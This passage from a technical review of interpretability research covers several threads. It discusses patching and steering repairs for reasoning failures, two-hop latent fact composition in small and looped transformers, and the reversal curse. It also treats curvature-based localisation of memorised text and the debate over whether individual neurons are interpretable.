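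In Llama 3 8B, patching works best in layers 1 to 8, although the difference between the clean and damaged runs grows with depth. This is partly because an early patch also corrects everything that later layers compute from it. In the first few layers, patching comes close to correcting the typing errors themselves. A successful early patch is therefore good evidence that a clean input would have led to the right answer, but weak evidence that the early layers contain a fault.

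A model's final activations can change a lot without causing an error. On three other kinds of typing error, Llama's final activations changed about five times as much as Phi-3.5-mini's, yet Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi-3.5-mini.

### Why a reversible failure can resist repair

Patching reversed 72% of the sampled failures in Llama 3 8B, but the best repair that Han and colleagues found, a steering vector, corrected only 12.2% (27 of 222). They averaged the difference between activations on the original and reworded problems and added the result to the model's activations. Retraining layers 3 to 5 corrected 11.3%. A direct edit to Qwen's MLP weights made that model slightly worse and often produced malformed output.

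Patching has an advantage over any general repair because it uses the correct activations for the exact problem the model fails. Someone who has only the reworded version does not have those activations. A steering vector applies the same correction to every problem, but different problems may require opposite corrections. If one failure requires a value to rise by 1 and another requires it to fall by 1, patching can correct both, but the average correction is 0 and fixes neither. This could happen if "Sophia" is replaced with "Claire" in one problem and "Claire" with "Sophia" in another.

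Han and colleagues argue that the repair results confirm their failure types, because localised failures were the easiest to correct. The difference between Llama's 12.2% and Qwen's 7.2% could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09, two-proportion test), although Llama's lead over Mistral is clearer. In models this unstable, almost any small disturbance might also correct some wrong answers. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how many of the corrections are due to the steering vector's direction.

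These percentages also leave out correct answers that the repair makes wrong. Labiosa and colleagues measured the net effect of their adapters on accuracy with damaged text, and the largest gain in any layers of Llama 3 8B was 1.1 percentage points. Adapters lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in layers 0 to 4 and by 6.4 points in layers 5 to 9, even though patching works best in roughly these layers. These losses are consistent with the 11.3% that Han and colleagues report for layers 3 to 5. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 damaged problems. If a repair corrects 4 of them but turns 7 of the other 60 answers wrong, it fixes 10% of the failures and lowers accuracy by 3 points.

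Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses to early-layer adapters changing the input to every later layer, including on clean text. Their measurements support this, since earlier adapters disturbed the model's activations on clean problems more. However, the worst results in Phi-3.5-mini came from layers 10 to 14, not from layers 1 to 8, where patching worked best. The training method may also be partly to blame, since adapters in all layers at once reduced accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 to 14.1 points.

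In the same study, an attempted repair using an earlier version of one adapter seemed to raise Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy by 7.3 points. The evaluation had cut off every response after 100 tokens, which favoured whichever model wrote shorter solutions. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

A repair that does not require locating a cause has worked better, at least on a different set of failures. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to difficult variants it had failed, then tested it on templates not used in training. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 83.0%, compared with 72.9% after training on the easiest variants it had failed. After training on the difficult variants, it solved 73.7% to 85.7% of the test problems it had previously got wrong, depending on their difficulty. If those difficulty groups cover all its earlier errors,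 as the description of the test suggests, about one in six of its previously correct answers became wrong.

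## Combining two learned facts

To answer a two-hop question, a model must recall two facts from training and use one to find the other, whereas a word problem states every fact needed. A model may answer correctly that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati, yet name the wrong city when asked where the director of *Jaws* was born. The bridge between the two facts is Spielberg, whose name does not appear in the question. In most of the studies below, the model has to answer immediately, without writing "Spielberg" first.

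A model that correctly says the director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati hasn't necessarily combined two facts, because the film and the city may have appeared together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together. Other researchers train small networks on invented facts, so they know exactly which combinations a network has seen.

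### Facts used in combination and facts learned alone

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 facts. Each fact linked the entity to another through one of 200 relations. The training data included all 40,000 facts individually, plus two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. These questions used only a fixed 95% of the facts, here called combined facts. The other 5%, the isolated facts, appeared only individually.

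This gives two tests. In the first, both facts appeared in other two-hop questions during training, but never in the same question. In the second, the network learned both facts, but its training never required combining either one with another fact.

In the main experiment, training included 7.2 two-hop questions for every combined fact. An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point its accuracy on new pairings never exceeded 9.2%. It approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On questions built from isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger networks and larger data sets showed the same pattern. A higher ratio of two-hop questions to facts shortened the delay, and with 18 questions per fact the network reached 96.7% on new pairings before it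 had finished fitting the training data.

### Why the later layers need their own copy

Wang and colleagues traced the computation with the logit lens and with activation patching between slightly different questions. In the fully trained network, the first five layers look up the bridge, and the last three use it to look up the answer. In the film example, layers 1 to 5 turn "*Jaws*, director" into Spielberg, and layers 6 to 8 turn "Spielberg, birthplace" into Cincinnati.

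When the question is simply where Spielberg was born, the lower layers can look up the answer. In a two-hop question, the lookup happens in the upper layers, which cannot access what the lower layers store, so the network needs a second copy of the fact there. Training encourages the network to store that copy only if some training question uses the fact as its second step, and none does so for isolated facts. On the questions it gets wrong, the network still finds the right bridge, which is consistent with a failure in the later lookup.

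The same account explains the delay. At first, the network mostly memorises the answer to each training question. With 38,000 combined facts, it must store 273,600 two-hop answers as well as the 40,000 facts, or 313,600 items in total. The circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training also penalises large weights, which in the long run favours the circuit because it stores fewer items. As this explanation predicts, a stronger penalty made the network generalise sooner.

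Wang and colleagues also trained networks on a comparison task, which is like learning two people's ages and then saying who is younger. Here the networks succeeded even with isolated facts, though again only after long training. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once, with only one copy of each fact, and the upper layers can compare the results. The contrast between the tasks is good evidence that the difficulty comes from doing one lookup after another rather than from using isolated facts.

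The researchers addressed the proposed cause by making the last four layers share their weights with the first four, so that whatever the lower layers stored was also available higher up. The network then began to answer two-hop questions about isolated facts, though it learned this much more slowly than it learned new pairings of combined facts.

### Which of the two facts matters

These networks failed on questions that combined two isolated facts, so accuracy alone could not show which fact caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested questions with only one isolated fact and found that networks eventually answered correctly when that fact was the first step, but never when it was the second. They then excluded training questions that used certain facts as the second step, but still allowed those facts as the first step.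 The network failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step and did as well as before on the rest.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the internal reason. They trained an eight-layer network for 3.5 million steps, using the same numbers of entities, relations and facts as Wang and colleagues. Each type of test had about 2,000 or 3,000 questions. The table gives percentage accuracy for this network and for "looped" networks, which pass their internal state through the same layers twice. The last column covers questions in ordinary language, built from a database of real facts.

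| First fact | Second fact | Standard | Looped | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | about 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Combined | over 80 | 97 | 98 |
| Combined | Isolated | almost 0 | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0 | 84 | 66 |

One possible cause is that the network represents the bridge inconsistently, so that its internal state for Spielberg differs depending on whether the question mentions *Jaws* or another film. To test this, the researchers took a two-hop question and replaced the bridge's internal state with the state for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually made a correct answer wrong. Later, the answer usually stayed correct, and this change coincided with rising accuracy on new questions. The change came earlier for bridges from combined facts than for bridges from isolated ones, which matches the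 order of the first two rows of the table.

Unstable representations can therefore explain why networks take so long to learn, but not why they still fail at the end of training. By then the representation of the bridge is stable, whichever kind of fact produced it, yet the network fails whenever the second fact is isolated.

Zhang and colleagues attribute those failures to the upper layers. When they blocked, in layers 6 to 8, the attention that carries information about the entity to the last position, single-fact questions were hardly affected, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Learning a fact on its own thus trains the upper layers only to pass on an answer that the lower layers have already found. This explanation is close to that of Wang and colleagues, but it emphasizes what the upper layers have learned to do rather than what they store.

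In a more direct test, the researchers trained only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, presented as internal states instead of words. The training included no two-hop questions about those facts, yet accuracy on such questions rose substantially. How much looping helps is less certain. The 84% in the table comes from the paper's main comparison, but an appendix reports about 60% for an eight-layer looped network and higher accuracy for deeper ones.

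### A bridge in the wrong format

Looping gives the second lookup access to every stored fact, but doesn't guarantee that it will work. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test in which the isolated facts concern a separate set of 500 entities. The looped network correctly answered 71.1% of new pairings of combined facts but only 8.3% of questions about isolated ones. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of nearly 1 in both cases. However, the internal state pointed in a different direction from the vector the network uses when the bridge's name appears in the input (a cosine similarity of about 0.3).

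The researchers corrected this between the two passes without any retraining. They replaced the state h at the bridge's position with

(1 − α)h + αe,

where e is the rescaled input vector of whichever entity the state already favoured most. With α = 0.1, accuracy on isolated facts rose to 25.9%, and at about 0.5 both kinds of question came close to 100%. The correction adds no information about the answer, because it only rewrites the network's own choice of bridge in a form that the first layer is used to. That makes it unusually clean evidence for a located cause.

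Fu and colleagues then built a similar correction into a new design and report near-perfect accuracy, but the design does not seem to work everywhere. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested it on another synthetic corpus, where it answered almost no questions whose bridge appeared in none of the two-hop training examples. Two versions of their own looped design were almost perfectly accurate when trained to predict only the answers. When they trained the looped design to predict every token, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though the network could still recall both facts.

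### When the first answer comes too late

Large pretrained models are trained on far more varied text, and nobody controls which combinations of facts it includes. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six of these models with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly.

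To find out when the bridge appears, they copied the internal state at "Imagine" into a separate prompt for describing an entity and checked whether the model described Lennon. They then used "back-patching" to test whether a failure could be due to the bridge appearing too late. They took a state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue, so that the information went through some of the layers again. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge first appeared and the percentage of failures that back-patching corrected.

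| Model | Layer, correct answers | Layer, failures | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

In three of the models, the bridge appeared clearly later when the model failed than when it answered correctly. The timing differed little in Llama 2 7B, and in two other models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures. The averages also leave out the many questions for which the method never found the bridge. Lateness is therefore a plausible cause of some failures, but it does not explain them in general.

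The back-patching results are more consistent, but a failure counts as corrected if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, so some corrections could be accidental, as with the layer-by-layer ablations on reworded maths problems. Testing patches from unrelated questions would show how many are. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical repair, because it requires knowing the right layers in advance.

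Facts that a model has learned recently seem especially hard to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after further training on invented facts, could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Perhaps the real facts appeared in enough contexts during training for the models to use them in either step of the reasoning, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

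### Progress in newer models

Recent models do much better. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes tests with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without written steps, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so its score relies on a workaround that may have missed some hidden reasoning.

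GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes an informal test with 24 handwritten questions. To answer one of them, a model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital furthest downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero.

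The Information first reported that Astra uses a looped design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI researchers criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping. Looping is a natural explanation for the improvement, given the small-network experiments, but Astra also differs from Sol in other ways. A fair test would compare two otherwise similar models, only one of which loops.

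Language models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt, so missing copies of facts cannot be the only obstacle. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to complete a sentence with the right birth year for one of the second three. The best model scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. These models had not reliably learned to do two lookups in a row.

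### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a related failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2024). A model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. It can retrieve the fact only when asked about Alice, much as the small networks could use an isolated fact on its own but not as a second step. The reversed question has to follow logically from the original, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, and swapping the two names does not ensure this.

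The failure depends partly on how developers train the model. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on facts stated in one direction, and it answered almost no reversed questions correctly. With modified training data, it answered 50% correctly. A model that predicts text from left to right can therefore partly overcome the reversal curse.

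### What writing out the steps repairs

When a model writes "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg" before answering, the bridge (Spielberg) becomes ordinary text. The next lookup starts at the first layer, from the input vector for Spielberg's name, and can use the lower layers' copy of the fact. This avoids failures in which the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, or the bridge arrives too late or in the wrong format. In the failures that Biran and colleagues selected, the model could already answer both single-fact questions, so writing the bridge should reduce the task to questions it can answer. They expect written reasoning to work far better than back-patching.

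*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) compares training methods and also finds that written steps worked better on two-hop questions than most methods without them, though the paper's own method nearly matched them. Such results imply that the model has the facts but fails to connect them within a single pass. They cannot show which of the three internal causes was responsible, because writing the bridge down avoids all of them.

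Extra text can also help when it doesn't contain the bridge. In the LessWrong tests, adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The numbers don't feed the bridge back into the first layer, so some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from having more positions to compute at.

Written steps help less with the reversal curse, at least in principle, because the model would have to produce Alice's name before it could recall whom she married. They can also fail when the relevant facts are hard to find. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro about 28,000 facts and comparisons in its prompt and asked it to compare the ages of two people, which could only be worked out through other people. Its accuracy was 28.7% when it answered directly. When it wrote out its reasoning, accuracy fell to 11.3%,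 mostly because it searched for a while and then concluded that the question could not be decided.

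## Memorised text and general skills inside a model

The small networks in the previous section first memorised the answers to their training questions and learned to combine facts only much later. Large language models also solve problems they have never seen and can recite passages of their training text word for word. The output alone often doesn't show whether a model used a general skill or recalled memorised text, so researchers have looked for parts of the network that support general skills and parts that store specific text.

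### Moving layers from one network to another

In an early test of this kind, described in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, added untrained layers on top and trained only the new layers on B. If the resulting network classified B as well as network B did, the copied layers must have held features useful for both halves.

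The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly when the researchers copied three layers, and more when they copied four to seven. A control showed that the shift from general to specialised features explained only part of this drop. When the researchers copied layers from network B itself and retrained the rest on B, accuracy still fell for three to six copied layers, most of all for four and five. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training in ways that new upper layers could not relearn. This effect explained most of the loss in layers 3 to 5, and specialisation explained most of it in layers 6 and 7.

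How general a layer appears also depends on the second task. Yosinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% when the halves were random. Layers from the dissimilar task still worked better than layers with random weights. Yosinski and colleagues therefore treat generality as a matter of degree, measured for a particular pair of tasks.

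Their control also applies to later work, because a component that stops working when moved may still hold something general in a form that only its neighbours can use. Similarly, the looped networks in the previous section found the right bridge but represented it in a format that their first layer could not use.

### Concepts that recur across inputs and networks

A layer contains many features, so a layer-by-layer test cannot show which of them transfer. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, look instead for combinations of input parts that affect the output jointly. They hide some parts of an input and record the network's score v for the parts that remain visible. The joint effect of a set of parts S is

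I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S.

The joint effect of two words is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Li and Zhang's example is "green hand", an expression for a beginner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for the meaning "beginner" is 2.0 with both words, 0.2 with "green" alone, 0.1 with "hand" alone and 0 with neither. The joint effect is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7, so most of the score comes from the combination.

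The joint effects of all possible combinations add up to a network's score whatever it has learned, so the calculation would produce "concepts" even for a network that had only memorised its data. Li and Zhang therefore checked whether the same combinations recur in small networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. On a typical input, only 20 to 80 combinations had a considerable effect. Across inputs of the same class, a list of 30 to 100 combinations usually covered at least 60% to 80% of the strongest ones. Two networks trained for the same task shared 50% to 95% of their combinations, and the strongest ones were shared most often. For randomly chosen combinations, the overlap was usually below 5%.

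When Li and Zhang gave some of the training examples random labels, fewer combinations recurred across inputs. This is expected if recurrence distinguishes concepts from memories, because a network can fit a wrong label only by memorising the example. But recurrence does not guarantee robustness. In another experiment, every bird was blue and every background red, and the networks relied largely on colour instead of combining different parts of the image. A colour rule could recur across all these images and in every network, yet fail on a brown bird. The method also uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't locate a concept inside the network.

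### Searching for the weights behind recited text

Text that a model recites from its training data is a useful test case for localisation because the experimenter often knows which passage the output depends on. Recitation also matters in practice because a model may reproduce private or copyrighted text.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Pratyush Maini and colleagues searched image classifiers for the smallest set of neurons whose removal changed a network's answer on one memorised image while leaving its answers on other images largely intact. About five neurons were often enough, and they were scattered across layers rather than concentrated near the output. The researchers also trained networks with certain neurons reserved for particular examples. Switching those neurons off reduced accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3%. Developers can therefore confine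 memorisation if they plan for it before training, but this doesn't help with existing models.

It was unclear whether existing methods could find the neurons that store memorised text in language models. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues (2024) tested five methods in two ways. In the first test, they trained a model on new text by changing only a small, known set of weights, then checked whether each method found that set. In the second, they switched off the neurons that each method had chosen for a passage the model had already memorised, and measured how much of the passage it could no longer reproduce. The methods ranked consistently across the two tests, and all five located memorised text to some extent. However, even the successful methods chose neurons that were not specific to one passage.

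One reason may be that reciting a passage also takes general skill. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts inserted passages into the continued training of Pythia models. Copies of a model from later in its training, presumably better at language, memorised the passages more readily. The researchers also found that the internal states that trigger a recitation are spread across the model, and that the model uses its ordinary ability to predict language while reciting. For instance, to reproduce "the key is under the blue pot", a model may need to remember "blue" but can predict "the" and "under" largely from grammar and common sense.

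This complicates any ablation test, because removing a component that helps to predict common words would interrupt the recitation even if the component stored none of the passage. Huang and colleagues also tested methods meant to make a model forget specific text. These methods often left the text recoverable and made the model worse at language, as one would expect if memory and general skills rely on many of the same components.

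### Ranking weights by how many examples use them

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire rank directions in a model's weights by how strongly its predictions depend on them across a large body of text, then remove the lowest-ranked directions. They do this without searching for any particular passage.

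The ranking uses curvature, which measures how fast predictions change as the weights move away from their trained values. For a small change δ in the weights, the average shift in the model's output probabilities is approximately

½ δᵀFδ, where F = (1/N) Σ Fₓ.

The shift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each matrix Fₓ describes how sensitive the output on example x is to every weight, and F, the Fisher information, is the average of these matrices over N examples.

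*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) explains why this average should separate skills from memories. Sensitivities add up when many examples use the same direction, but when only one example uses it, dividing by N makes the average tiny. Suppose that 10,000 examples each have a sensitivity of 1 to a direction involved in grammar, and that one of them, a memorised passage, also has a sensitivity of 100 to a direction that no other example uses. The average is 1 for the grammar direction and 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the passage's direction. The weights that store a memorised example can therefore have high curvature when measured on that example alone but low curvature on average.

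F is too large to calculate in full for a real layer. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so F would have 40 million rows and 40 million columns. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces F with two much smaller matrices, A and G. The matrix A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of inputs to the layer. The matrix G is the average of ggᵀ, where g describes how the loss responds to each of the layer's outputs. A's eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are input patterns at right angles to each other, and its eigenvalues α₁, α₂, … measure how strongly each pattern occurs. G's eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are output patterns, and its eigenvalues γ₁, γ₂, … measure how much each pattern matters to the predictions.

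The layer's weight matrix W can then be written as

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each term converts one input pattern into one output pattern, and its estimated curvature is γᵢαⱼ. In a toy layer with γ values of 4 and 0.5 and α values of 3 and 0.2, the four terms have curvatures of 12, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two account for 13.5 of the total of 14.4, or 94%. The edit needs no list of memorised passages. It keeps high-curvature terms like these and sets the coefficients cᵢⱼ of the others to zero, however large those coefficients are.

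### What the edit removes

The curvature edit suppressed recitation more effectively than BalancedSubnet and did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. BalancedSubnet is an existing method that learns from known memorised passages which weights to switch off. In one example, the original model completed a website notice by saying that an item "has been saved to read later from any device". After the curvature edit, it wrote that the item "is currently saved to", followed by another fragment of website text. After BalancedSubnet, it only repeated the word "measure".

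The samples also include a list of numbers that rises in steps of ten. The original model continued it to 197 and then restarted with 008, 018 and 028. The model with the curvature edit followed it as far as 008 but went on with 019, 029 and 039, keeping the step of ten but losing the exact sequence. BalancedSubnet left the recited list unchanged. A comparison edit used the singular values of the weights, a standard way of ranking the parts of a matrix by size. It also disrupted each of these continuations, so the samples do not establish that curvature is the right basis for the edit.

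After the curvature edit, models got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from their weights, but they could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage, and their logical reasoning was largely intact. General damage would probably have affected all four abilities. Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions in the weights, even when the particular sum or fact is not a memorised training example.

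For arithmetic, this agrees with the earlier evidence that language models add and subtract by combining many narrow rules. A neuron that responds only to subtractions with results from 150 to 180 affects few texts, so the weights behind it should have low average curvature. The same should hold for the lookup feature for sums of 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An edit that removes rarely used directions should damage both, along with the model's recitation of memorised text.

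An ability can also have low average curvature because the text used for the calculation rarely exercises it. Suppose a procedure for addition works for every sum and has a sensitivity of 50 on sums, but only one text in a thousand contains a sum. Its average curvature would be 50/1,000 = 0.05, far below that of grammar. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could recalculate the curvature on text full of arithmetic and repeat the edit. If the model then kept its arithmetic but still lost the ability to recite memorised text, the earlier decline in arithmetic would mostly reflect how rare sums are in ordinary text.

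### Tests with deliberately memorised data

Bernstein and colleagues tested the idea in small networks where they knew what the network had memorised. They calculated F exactly for each layer, so their results do not depend on K-FAC. In the first experiment, they added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and trained a ResNet-20 classifier until it got every training image right. The random labels followed no rule, so the network could only memorise them.

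The researchers then edited one layer at a time, keeping only its k directions of highest curvature. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions preserved nearly all of the accuracy on real photographs, but the network then classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. Accuracy on training photographs and new ones rose together as k increased, so the edit did not favour photographs the network had already seen. In the last layer, increasing k raised accuracy on photographs and noise images at the same rate, and about 5% of the directions carried nearly everything the layer contributed. Memorised and general information may therefore be separable in one layer and mixed in another.

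In the second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training photographs wrong labels. After some of the edits, the network assigned many of these photographs to their true classes, at a rate well above chance. It had memorised the wrong labels but also kept information that could identify the objects. This result is closer to a repair than that of the first experiment, because removing the memorised labels uncovered correct answers.

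The results depended heavily on which examples the researchers used to calculate the curvature. When they used only correctly labelled photographs and edited all layers together, the network began to ignore the wrong labels. When they used a sample of the full training set, including the wrong labels, the separation broke down, although it remained visible in some individual layers. The second case is closer to what a developer faces, since someone who already knew which labels were wrong could correct them and retrain. This finding also makes it more plausible that the loss of arithmetic in language models may depend on the text used to calculate curvature.

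A third experiment tested memorised tasks instead of memorised inputs. A small transformer was given several pairs of x and y that followed a hidden linear rule, y = wᵀx, and was trained to predict the next y. During training, it first learned to infer new rules from the examples in the prompt, then lost some of this ability as it memorised the limited set of rules used in training. Editing the MLP block in the second of its three layers made the network worse on the memorised rules but better on new ones, closing roughly half of the gap to its best earlier performance. The same edit to the attention block in that layer only made the network worse.

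This is the clearest case in which removing memorised material repairs a failure on new inputs, but the network is very small and performs one artificial task. The method also can't target one memory at a time. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish it from unlearning, in which a developer wants a model to forget only a chosen passage.

A related measure for image generators has a similar limit. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss with respect to training images instead of weights. This curvature rises as a diffusion model begins to copy its training data, and at that point it is higher for copied images than for others. But it does not indicate how often the model will reproduce a particular image.

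### Whether single neurons are legible

The methods above that rank or remove directions all assume that useful units may be spread across many neurons. If each neuron had one clear function, researchers could check directly whether it represented a general concept or a stored detail. For years, most researchers thought they could not do this, partly because of superposition and partly because of some striking examples of neurons with unrelated functions. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, argued that many neurons and circuits in the image classifier InceptionV1 were understandable. But the best-known example of a neuron with unrelated functions also came from InceptionV1. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

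In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread such evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, he says the neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts. If he is right, the neuron holds one visual concept that transfers between two very different objects. It should also respond to other objects with the same shape, and removing the V from a picture of a cat should lower its response.

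In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes retraining InceptionV1 with the same training data and model size, but with design changes that help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated things.

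Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to neurons that expand from one pattern to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think them unrelated. Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on the weakest activation counted and on what is regarded as a single job.

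Critics dispute how much follows from this. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts, who co-wrote the study of verbatim recall above, said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

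Hilton's objection and the 90% figure can both be right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. For arithmetic, researchers could describe most of the important neurons as simple rules but could not fully explain why the model gets particular sums wrong.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) later tested parts of the claim more directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the questions are unrelated, the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about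 1% of the time or less.

Researchers also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This could explain why a memory is hard to find even when individual neurons are easy to interpret. Each fact could consist of a particular combination of neurons, most of which the model also uses elsewhere. The neuron for "John", for example, is not specific to one fact. Removing the neurons would then damage other facts, and removing only the combination would require finding it first.

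*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's own follow-up, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one time. The evidence includes a test on a Qwen model whose neurons are grouped into many blocks called experts, only some of which are used for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's average loss by 2.9%.

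inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore involve more parts as models grow, even if each part is easy to describe.

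Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Averaging gives a memorised passage low curvature, and it also means that a model could lose the passage, or fail on an unusual input, with little change in the average. A neuron that seems dispensable in this test might still matter for a particular failure.

### A scale between concept and memory

The evidence fits a continuous scale from memorised to general better than two separate kinds of component. In the transplanted image networks, features became less general from layer to layer, and how general they were depended on the second task. In language models, the edit that removes recited text also weakens arithmetic, even though the models can do many sums that were not in their training data. Some cases are near the ends of the scale. For example, learning the labels of the noise images doesn't help with other images, while early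 visual features were useful for every class tested.

Bernstein and colleagues offer a measure that could place a direction on such a scale. If cᵢ is the contribution of example i to the curvature of a direction, the direction's participation ratio over n examples is

Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²).

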